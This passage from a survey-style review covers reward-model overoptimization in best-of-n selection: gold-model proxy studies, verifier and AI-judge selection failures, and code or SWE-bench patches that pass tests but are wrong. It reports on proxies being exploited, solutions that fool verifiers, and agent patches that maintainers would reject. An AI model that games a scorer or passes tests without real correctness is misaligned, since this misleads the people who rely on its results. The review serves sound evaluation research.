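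In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) reported a less favourable result. They trained their reward models on people's preferences instead of a gold model's labels and used a larger reward model only to grade the outcome. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch that differed only in the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. The resulting 25 reward models for each size and task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretrainings chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining with the one choosing the answer also rated its choices higher than the others did, which means they shared some of its errors.

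An ensemble of reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, like those of Coste and colleagues, is less varied than it looks. When best-of-n was used to choose summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summary beat one from the original model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 90% with five that were pretrained separately.

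Ensemble members still shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the ensembles for reinforcement learning, the share of assistant answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, and those from models trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. All the members of an ensemble rewarded these changes, so neither averaging their scores nor penalizing disagreement could prevent them. Best-of-64 selection moves a model much less than reinforcement learning does, so it would produce milder forms of these changes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors cancel, but the result converges on whatever bias they share.

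### Favouring typical answers

Another remedy keeps a single proxy and changes the selection rule. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, first reproduced the rise and fall with very weak proxies. They trained the proxies on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons, and the gold model on the full set of 9,600. The rank correlations between proxy and gold scores were only 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36 (1 means the same ordering, 0 means no relation). With limited training data, quality declined once n passed 32.

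The rule scores each candidate by adding its proxy score to its average similarity to all the candidates, with the similarity multiplied by a weight. Similarity means closeness in meaning, measured using another language model's numerical representations of the answers. An unusual answer therefore needs a higher proxy score to win. A weight of zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large weight selects the most typical answer regardless of its proxy score.

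The main experiments used n up to 128 and three ready-made proxies, whose scores had correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 with those of a separate gold model. The new rule beat best-of-n on gold score in most settings. The answers it chose had lower proxy scores, so the improvement would have looked like a loss if only the proxy score had been measured.

The rule helped only when the proxy was poor. With a proxy trained on 4,000 clean comparisons, it did no better than best-of-n. Jinnai and colleagues also used the gold model to choose the rule's weight on a separate set of prompts, then graded the results with the same model. This gave the rule some advantage, although ten prompts were enough to find a good weight. A preference for typical answers would presumably do harm on hard problems, where most candidates are wrong and the right answer is unusual.

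### Gold-model studies since 2025

Researchers now routinely use gold models to test new kinds of reward model. *APLOT* (2025) used a 27-billion-parameter gold model and 300 prompts unlike the training data, and the gold score of answers chosen by its new proxy rose steadily up to an n of about 400. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three proxies over the same range. The conventional proxy ranked first by the scores each proxy gave its own choices, but last by the gold model's scores for those same choices.

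Khalaf and colleagues treated one reward model as the truth and made a proxy that agreed with it exactly, except among the top-scoring answers, where the proxy score fell as the true score rose. As n grew, best-of-n became more likely to choose a bad answer. Because they introduced the defect themselves, the experiment can compare selection rules but cannot show how often real scorers have such a defect.

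*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the largest direct successor to the 2022 experiment. Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of training comparisons, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels. For each proxy, they then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score at any n.

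The peak grew linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The growth is very slow, and on the fitted curve half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000. A fit to log M was nearly as good, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so for the smallest proxy the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. For the larger proxies, statistical tests favoured the square root.

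Aouad and colleagues also derived a ceiling. If gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method of selection can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL part explains why Gao's curve starts out proportional to √KL, and it limits a to about 1.4 standard deviations. The other part holds because M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, and the best of that many draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of the logarithm. Once KL passes the second part, further selection cannot raise the ceiling. In terms of candidates, the useful n grows at most in proportion to the amount of training data.

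The ceiling only limits how good the outcome can be, so it does not predict a decline. The measured peaks are the best results that someone with the gold scores could have reached.

### Errors the gold model cannot reveal

Gao and colleagues show the answers selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the proxy selected "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it selected an answer about a pothole that lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. That answer's gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so by the experiment's own measure, going from ten candidates to 30,000 improved the answer. Results for single questions are noisy, and the law describes averages over many questions, but averaging does not remove a consistent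 bias in the gold model.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied training instead of best-of-n. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and had learned to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. It agreed with the votes 79% of the time. On a fixed set of stories, proxies that reasoned before giving a verdict matched the gold model more often than proxies that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight settings, the gold model gave higher peak ratings to writing models trained with the proxies that answered directly.

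The gold model also answered directly, and it came from the same Qwen3 family as every proxy. When Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 judge compare the two kinds of writer, it preferred the gold model's favourites in 42 of 80 cases. That is close to chance, and 80 cases are too few to settle the matter. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the favoured writer at its peak opened with the same line.

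A proxy looks better than it is when it shares an architecture or training data with the model that stands in for the truth. In the 2022 experiment, all the reward models had the GPT-3 architecture, and the gold model had supplied every training label. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this design misses any difference between the labels and what people actually want. Eisenstein and colleagues observed the effect of shared training data directly. Their larger reward model had been trained on the same preferences as the scorers, and its ratings showed less damage after reinforcement learning than those of a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on those preferences.

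The bias can also run the other way. A large gold model may have quirks that a small proxy cannot learn, so a fall in gold score may partly reflect answers that no longer match those quirks. A peak at n = 147 would therefore describe one gold model and one proxy, and it would be unsafe to assume the same peak for human readers or another scorer. Comparisons under the same gold model, such as one proxy against five, are more reliable, provided that neither side matches the gold model's quirks more closely.

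None of these gold models checks whether an answer is correct. Most learned to predict preferences. If a gold model gave high scores to polished wrong answers, as the scorer did in the earlier example, its scores would keep rising long after accuracy had begun to fall.

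## Experiments on problems with known answers

Researchers can use an answer key to check whether an answer is correct, which they can't do with a gold model. In the usual experiment, a model generates n candidates for each question, and a scorer picks one without seeing the key. The researchers then mark the chosen answer against the key. They also mark the rejected candidates to find out why the scorer's choice failed when it is wrong.

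A wrong final answer is either a generation failure or a selection failure. In a generation failure, none of the n candidates is correct, so no scorer could have helped. In a selection failure, at least one candidate is correct, but the scorer picks an incorrect one. The fraction of questions with generation failures is 1 minus coverage, and the fraction with selection failures is the selection gap.

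Accuracy therefore equals coverage multiplied by the scorer's success rate on questions that have a correct candidate. A larger pool raises coverage, but it also gives the scorer more wrong candidates to reject, which can lower the success rate. Accuracy falls once the success rate shrinks proportionally faster than coverage grows.

### More candidates than the scorer could use

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tested verification on grade-school mathematics. They had a model with 6 billion parameters write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and labelled a solution right if its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model of the same size, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right. On new problems, the solution the verifier scored highest out of 100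 was right slightly more often than a single answer from a model with 175 billion parameters.

Accuracy rose as the number of candidates per problem increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that larger searches are more likely to find "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The decline is solid evidence of overoptimization because they measured accuracy against an answer key. Their explanation was a conjecture, but two of their other results fit it. A small verifier paired with a large generator did much better than the reverse, which led them to suspect that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics. Majority voting among the solutions the verifier ranked highest also improved accuracy. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200. A single solution that fools the verifier can win best-of-n, but it loses a vote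 unless other solutions reach the same wrong answer.

Brown and colleagues took the number of candidates to 10,000. Coverage kept growing over these four orders of magnitude, and for most models and tasks it roughly followed

coverage ≈ exp(a·n^b),

where a and b are negative constants that differ by model and task. Every tenfold increase in n then shrinks the logarithm of coverage by the same factor. On competition mathematics, a tiny model called Pythia-160M went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Some of that must be luck, since a model that is right once in 370 attempts gets many chances to guess a short numerical answer.

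Brown and colleagues selected answers by majority voting, by highest reward-model score, and by a vote weighted by reward-model scores. The accuracy of all three methods levelled off, at about 100 candidates according to one statement in the paper and at several hundred according to another. For Llama-3-8B on competition mathematics, the share of problems with no correct candidate fell from 17% at 100 candidates to under 2% at 10,000, but the share where a correct candidate was present but not selected rose by almost as much.

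Majority voting has to level off, because the most common answer in a large pool is the model's most likely answer, and rare correct answers cannot outvote it. A reward model can select a rare correct answer, so its plateau means that correct answers were no more common at the very top of its ranking than slightly further down.

### Dropping good solutions before they are finished

Verifiers can also guide a search while the solutions are still incomplete. In step-level beam search, a model proposes many possible next steps, a verifier ranks the partial solutions, and only the top few continue. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, kept 8 of 64 partial solutions at each step and classified every failure. They called it a selection failure if at some step the verifier dropped every partial solution that could still lead to the right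 answer, and a generation failure if at some step there was none to keep. Selection failures made up 77% to 89% of the total, depending on the model and the test problems.

These percentages depend on how one decides that a partial solution "could still lead to the right answer". Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution 4 or 16 times and counted it as valid if any completion matched the answer key. A completion that matches by luck makes a hopeless partial solution look valid and adds to the selection failures. This method can also miss a good partial solution if all of its completions happen to fail.

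They also compared search with independent attempts, counting a problem as solved if any finished solution was right. This measures coverage, not the final choice of one answer. With one finished solution per problem, search led by 7 points on the hardest competition problems. With 32, it trailed by 24 points, even though it had evaluated eight candidate steps for every solution it kept. The verifier had narrowed the pool to solutions it scored highly, and the right ones were often not among them. In every setting tested, choosing the surviving solutions partly at random kept a valid one more often than strictly following the verifier's ranking.

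### AI judges as rerankers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, built a benchmark called JETTS to test whether AI judges are good at choosing. Eight models answered problems in mathematics, programming and instruction following, and ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters chose among ten candidates per problem. One candidate was the model's default answer, produced by taking the likeliest next token each time, and the other nine came from random sampling. The benchmark reports a normalized measure of helpfulness,

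h = (judge's pick − default answer) / (perfect pick − default answer),

where each term is the average performance of the answers chosen that way. A judge with h = 0 is no better than always returning the default answer, and a perfect judge has h = 1.

The best judge averaged 0.177, and four of the ten averaged below zero. A random pick averaged −0.193, because sampled answers tended to be worse than the default one. If the default answer is right 60% of the time and a perfect pick 80%, these averages correspond to accuracies of 63.5% for the best judge and 56.1% for a random pick. The best judge therefore closes 31% of the gap between random and perfect picks, but it is only 3.5 points more accurate than the default answer, which needs no judge. Comparing a judge only with a random pick can make it look more useful than it is.

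Judges mostly helped a little in mathematics, though none reliably beat majority voting, and mostly did harm in programming. Results were best for instruction following. There, the judges improved scores on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo decides which answer is better, but not on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer obeyed the instructions. Some of the apparent gain may therefore be agreement between one AI judge and another.

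These problems barely showed up on ordinary judge benchmarks. On RewardBench, a popular one, the 8-billion-parameter version of the judge Skywork-Critic was only about 4 points less accurate than the 70-billion version, but as rerankers they scored 0.039 and 0.177 respectively. Zhou and colleagues think part of the difference arises because different models wrote the answers in each RewardBench pair, so a judge can tell them apart by style. Best-of-n candidates all come from one model and look much more alike. Among judges that graded each answer separately from 1 to 5, the most lenient also often gave all ten candidates the same high mark, so the tie-break determined which one was chosen.

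### Spending more on each verdict

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), at Google, got the opposite result in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 candidate solutions per question and check each one up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the candidate as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and judged it right or wrong. They chose the candidate with the best average verdict. If the top candidates had nearly equal averages but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

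| Test | Questions | Single answer correct | Majority vote correct | Verified choice correct | At least one candidate correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and 15 AIME questions are too few to show much, but the gain of 22 questions over majority voting in LiveBench Reasoning is substantial. One AIME problem shows how verification can succeed where voting cannot. Of 200 candidates, 124 gave the answer 1, and one gave the correct answer, 601. The average verdict was 36% for 1 and 98% for 601.

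Zhao and colleagues also measured the scorer's success rate on questions that had at least one correct candidate, excluding those that majority voting already solved. This rate rose as n grew, though one would expect it to fall. They attribute the rise to larger pools being more likely to contain a correct solution that is rigorous and clearly written, which makes it easier to verify.

The plateau that Brown and colleagues found therefore came from their scorers and isn't inevitable with repeated sampling. Averaging many verdicts removes noise but not the judge's consistent biases. On MATH, averaging alone got 457 questions right, three fewer than majority voting, and adding direct comparisons raised the total to 467. The experiment stopped at 200 candidates, below the 400 at which accuracy peaked in the 2021 experiment, so it doesn't rule out a later decline. The full procedure would cost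 about $650 per question at the prices of the time, or about $12 with cheap preliminary checks and a smaller model as verifier.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models both as generators and as verifiers on problems with answer keys. Verifiers recognized correct answers more often on easy problems. How often they caught wrong answers depended mainly on the generator, and strong generators' errors were harder to detect. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the accuracy gap between a 9-billion-parameter generator and a 27-billion-parameter one shrank by 76%. When the generator was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o sometimes helped no more than a much smaller verifier, and neither helped much.

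### Choosing an answer or solving the problem again

A strong verifier may solve the problem and pick the candidate that agrees with its own answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests for this with recent models. Qwen3.5-27B answered 1,837 six-option questions about videos eight times each, and other models watched the videos and chose among its answers. A random pick was correct on 55.6% of questions, majority voting on 58.9%, and the best verifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 62.0%. At least one candidate was correct on 78.8% of questions (the coverage). The other 21% were generation failures, and the best verifier missed an available correct answer on about 17% (selection failures). With 16 candidates, coverage rose to 82.5%, but majority voting stayed at 59.0%.

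Not all of those selection failures were avoidable, since eight blind guesses among six options would include the right one 77% of the time.

The experiment also asks the verifier the same questions with the candidates hidden, to separate its ability to choose an answer from its ability to solve the problem. The Selection Increment is the verifier's accuracy when choosing minus its accuracy on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 54.1% of questions on its own, and seeing the candidates added 7.9 points. Phi-3.5, a weak model, gained 19.3 points, from 32.5% to 51.8%, but still scored 7 points below majority voting, which needs no verifier. A large increment can therefore just mean that the verifier is bad at the task.

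The reverse happened on another video benchmark, TempCompass. Choosing among eight attempts, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 picked the correct answer 87.2% of the time, 8 points above majority voting. That gain would normally count as a success for best-of-n, but Muse scored about a point higher when it answered the questions without seeing any candidates, so an operator could have skipped the eight attempts and asked Muse directly.

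Verifiers also sometimes returned an option that none of the candidates had proposed, and the usual scoring counts such an answer as a successful selection if it is correct. When *Selecting or Solving?* counts only answers that a candidate proposed and corrects for multiple comparisons, the largest margin over majority voting on the 1,837 questions is no longer statistically significant. On a benchmark where majority voting reached 91%, the two strongest verifiers both did worse than majority voting.

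The earlier numbers in this section come from models of 2021 to 2024, and today's models solve most of the same mathematics problems in one attempt. Neither the peak at 400 candidates nor the plateau at 100 is a sensible setting for a current system, and a helpfulness of 0.177 is little guide to how a current judge would perform. The split between the two kinds of failure can be measured for any model, but selection's share of the failures should be compared only at equal n. Generation failures become rarer as the pool grows, so selection's share rises even if the number of selection failures stays constant. In the results of Brown and colleagues, it rose from 71% at n = 100 to 97% at n = 10,000.

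### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Most answer keys contain only the final answer, so a candidate that reaches it by faulty reasoning counts as correct. Cobbe and colleagues show a solution that reaches the right number through a wrong explanation. Their verifier gave it a low score, which they considered appropriate but which counts as a mistake under the answer key. A scorer that checks the reasoning carefully can therefore appear less accurate than one that doesn't. The verifier's training labels included false positives of the same kind.

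Such cases are probably most common on hard problems. Brown and colleagues checked 105 chains of reasoning. Two of the 60 for problems that their model solved in at least a quarter of its attempts were flawed, compared with four of the 45 for harder problems. These numbers are small, but a difference would matter because correct answers are rare on the harder problems, where a scorer can help most.

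Some scorers often accept flawed solutions. Zhao and colleagues collected solutions that reached the right answer by coincidence despite fatal errors. GPT-4o rejected 22% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, 80%. Accepting these solutions does little harm if the user needs only a number, but it matters much more for a tutor or a proof, where the reasoning itself has to be correct.

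The answer key can also be wrong. In 10,000 attempts at one grade-school problem, Llama-3-70B never produced the listed answer, which Brown and colleagues found to be incorrect. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated from disagreements among contractors that about 1.7% of the problems were faulty or ambiguous. Such problems hardly matter when a model gets 60% right, but at 97% they could account for more than half of the failures, and a small difference between two scorers may come entirely from them.

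### Easy questions mistaken for good candidates

Researchers often summarize a scorer by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. If the two candidates may come from different questions, a scorer can get a high AUROC just by giving higher scores to candidates from easier questions.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten candidate answers to each. On the easy question, nine candidates are correct, and the scorer gives all ten a 1. On the hard question, one candidate is correct, and the scorer gives all ten a 0. Pairing each of the ten correct candidates with each of the ten incorrect ones makes 100 pairs.

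| Correct candidate from | Incorrect candidate from | Pairs | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | The correct one |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | Neither |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | Neither |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | The incorrect one |

The AUROC is high, at (81 + 9)/100 = 0.9, but the scorer is no help in best-of-n, which compares only candidates for the same question. Those candidates all get the same score, so the choice among them is random. It is correct 90% of the time on the easy question and 10% on the hard one, for an average of 50%, whereas perfect selection would give a correct answer to both.

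Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the pooled figure as a weighted average,

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions),

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18, the figure within questions is 0.5, and the figure between questions is 81/82, or about 0.99. If a study has only one answer per question, λ is zero, and the pooled figure contains no information about choosing among candidates.

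The effect is large in real data. Using only the difficulty of each problem, Bulut predicted success in 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also reconstructed a published method that predicts success from a model's internal activity after only four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among solutions to the same problem, which is no better than chance.

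Zhou and colleagues found a milder version in five open reasoning models. They scored each answer by the model's certainty, meaning how strongly it favoured particular next tokens. For every model and all four definitions of certainty, the scores separated easy questions from hard ones better than they separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the scores were close to useless for separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

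Knowing which questions are easy still helps decide how many candidates to generate. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in an answer to set that number, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. Compared with a majority vote over 256 answers to every question, this method generated 82% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%. Most of the benefit was in tokens saved, as one would expect from scores that mainly measure difficulty.

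Comparing candidates only within the same problem avoids crediting a scorer for ranking problems rather than candidates. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports the AUROC for programs both across all problems and within each problem, and treats the difference as the part that comes from ranking problems. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) evaluates best-of-32 only on problems with both correct and incorrect candidates, since every scorer does equally well on the others. It also reports separate results for problems where correct candidates are in the minority, where majority voting is most likely to fail.

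## Code that passes the tests but is wrong

A program either passes a test suite or fails it, so choosing by tests amounts to generating programs until one passes. Researchers find out how many passing programs are wrong by running them against a stricter suite or asking a project's maintainers to review them.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose that each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p, and that the tests pass a correct program with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. An attempt then produces a correct program that passes with probability a = τp, and a passing program of either kind with probability s = τp + f(1−p). The system returns the first program that passes. For this to be attempt k and correct, the k − 1 earlier attempts must all have failed the tests, so the probability is (1−s)^(k−1) × a. Adding this up over n attempts gives

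accuracy = (a/s) × (1 − (1−s)^n).

Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that generates all n programs and picks one of the passing ones at random. The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one program passes, which approaches 1 as n grows. The other factor, a/s, is the chance that a passing program is correct, and it doesn't depend on n. A program that passes on the thousandth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first, because the model generates both in the same way. Accuracy therefore never exceeds a/s, however large n is.

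This ceiling also limits how far a weak model can catch up with a strong one. Stroebl and colleagues point out that if a single attempt by the strong model is right more often than the weak model's passing programs are, the weak model can't match it, however many attempts it makes. The ceiling matters less at small n. Iyengar shows that false positives lower accuracy by at most n × f compared with tests that have none, so with five attempts and an f of 1%, accuracy falls by at most five percentage points.

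The share of wrong programs among those that pass stays constant for any one problem, but over a whole set of problems it rises with n, the number of attempts per problem. Easy problems yield a passing program within an attempt or two, so later passes are mostly on hard problems, where a larger share of the passing programs are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of problem, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Easy problems make up 58% of the total, and an attempt at one is right 87% of the time. An attempt at a hard problem is right 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Among programs that pass, 96% are right on easy problems but only 37% on hard ones. In the last two columns of the table below, returning a correct program earns one point, returning a wrong one loses one or two points, and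 the score is zero when no program passes.

| Attempts allowed | Some program passes | Returned program correct | Returned program wrong | Points per 100 problems, wrong costs 1 | Points per 100 problems, wrong costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 44.9 | 33.9 |
| 2 | 81.6% | 64.4% | 17.2% | 47.2 | 30.1 |
| 3 | 88.3% | 67.2% | 21.1% | 46.1 | 25.1 |
| 5 | 95.0% | 69.8% | 25.3% | 44.5 | 19.2 |
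| Unlimited | 100% | 71.6% | 28.4% | 43.2 | 14.9 |

A model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt would beat this one, however many attempts this one makes. Accuracy never falls as the number of attempts grows, but from the third attempt onwards a newly passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good, every further attempt is worth making. If the harm equals the benefit, it is best to stop after two attempts, and if the harm is twice the benefit, after one. Once the harm exceeds about five times the benefit, it is better not to use the model at all.

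### Short programs with stricter tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured false positives on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. They used the original tests as the scorer and counted a program as correct if it passed the extended suite, HumanEval+ or MBPP+, which adds many more tests to the same tasks. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. If the extended tests also missed errors, the real share of false positives would be higher.

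The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of programs that failed the extended tests among those that had passed the original ones. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Some of the weaker models could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks analyzed, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

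Stroebl and colleagues also read ten of the false positives. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers, and the original tests included no decimals. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs. A few rejections were debatable because the tasks didn't specify how to handle unusual inputs.

A stricter test suite can also contain errors. On 28 MBPP tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, regardless of which model wrote it, mainly because the extended suite compared large numbers incorrectly. Stroebl and colleagues excluded these tasks, which would otherwise have caused correct programs to be counted as false positives.

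To test how the harm from wrong code affects the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues replayed up to 200 attempts per HumanEval task in random order, setting the harm from a wrong program at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the benefit of a correct one. When the harm was 4 times the benefit, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, and when the harm was high enough, it was zero. The best number was often below ten, but not always. False positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, which could therefore make many more attempts when wrong code did little harm. The researchers found no explanation for this difference. They chose the harm levels themselves and didn't estimate how much harm a bug does in practice, which in security software could be far more than the benefit of a working program.

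The wrong programs were also harder to read. In separate runs, the models received instructions about naming, comments and length. Programs that passed only the original tests followed these instructions less well than programs that also passed the extended suite. This held for every model and all four measures. A reviewer who rejected untidy code would probably remove some of the wrong programs that passed the original tests, along with some correct ones.

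### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Iyengar reanalysed the same programs and reports that stronger models have a higher false positive rate. This rate is f, the share of wrong programs that pass, and on HumanEval it ranged from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured a different rate, the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is why the two results seem to conflict.

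Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests pass 5% of its wrong programs. Of every 1,000 attempts, 100 are correct and 45 are wrong but pass, so 31% of the passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 30% of its wrong programs, 900 are correct and 30 are wrong but pass, so only 3% of the passing programs are wrong. The strong model's mistakes are harder for the tests to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. An error rate measured for a test suite with one model therefore doesn't carry over to another model.

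Iyengar's SPLIT method uses the accuracy formula to plan within a budget. It estimates p, τ and f from a small set of labelled attempts, usually 8 to 64 per task, then predicts which combination of model, number of attempts and strictness will work best. On held-out tasks, the best version of the method for each setting came within 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

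A scorer's strictness matters because it also rejects some correct work. When a coding agent had only one attempt at each real software issue, filtering its patches (proposed code changes) with an AI verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second patch to replace the good ones the verifier rejected. The method was designed to use no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

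Once a program passes the tests, further attempts at that problem are wasted if all passing programs count equally. In simulations based on measured error rates for programming-contest problems, stopping at the first pass used 5% to 25% less of the budget for about the same accuracy. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised accuracy by 0.56 points on average.

### Patches for real software

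HumanEval tasks are small, and current models solve nearly all of them. Most recent work uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the issue's description and the project's code. Its patch counts as a success if the tests that failed because of the issue now pass and a set of tests that already passed still pass.

These tests also let wrong patches through. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier audits of SWE-bench patches. One examined 251 patches from a single agent by hand and found that 12.75% were incorrect but passed. The other found that on average 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong.

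*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively and found more wrong patches. It added tests for code that the original tests never reached. It also generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to expose them. This strengthened the test suites for about half of the 500 issues. The new suites rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

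The audits that produced the 7.8% and 19.78% figures used different agents, and the latest one searched harder for errors, so the difference doesn't show that patches got worse. The results also depend on whether the added tests are fair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some had tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes passed. Others had tests that required details the task description never mentioned, so working patches failed. Weak tests were the human reviewers' most common choice of main problem on 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated review, so estimates of how weak a suite is depend on the reviewer.

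### Patches that maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers can judge what tests don't measure. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any contribution. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and gave a reason when they rejected one.

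METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this correction, the models' scores were on average 24 points lower than their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. Even with the correction, maintainers would not have accepted about half of the passing patches.

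The maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the issue or broke other code, and others only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Their decisions therefore measure whether a patch is ready to use, which is a higher standard than correctness. Even when METR counted every patch that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests.

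The review also differed from ordinary practice. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, and the models had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Some maintainers may have recognized the human patches, which would have raised the 68% baseline and made the models look worse after the correction. The latest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the acceptance rates may be out of date for current models.

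METR reviewed single attempts, so the study measures how often passing patches are accepted, but not how that rate changes when a system keeps trying until a patch passes. For any one issue, more attempts would produce passing patches of the same average quality. Over a set of issues, the added passes would come mainly from the hard ones, so the overall acceptance rate would probably fall.

### Choosing and evaluating with different tests

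A program should be evaluated with different tests from the ones used to choose it. In the table for Llama 3.1 8B, evaluating the five-attempt system with the tests that chose its programs would give 95% accuracy, but its real accuracy is 70%. The overstatement grows from 11 points with one attempt to 28 with an unlimited number, so the measured benefit of extra attempts is inflated too. The 56% that Brown and colleagues reported on software issues was also measured with the tests used to choose the programs.

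An evaluation suite can include the tests used to choose programs, as HumanEval+ does, as long as it adds tests that played no part in the choice. It will still miss some errors. If the added tests catch 80% of the wrong programs that passed the first tests, a true error rate of 28% will be measured as 22%. Tests by the same author are also not fully independent, because someone who forgot about empty lists when writing some of the tests probably forgot about them in the rest.

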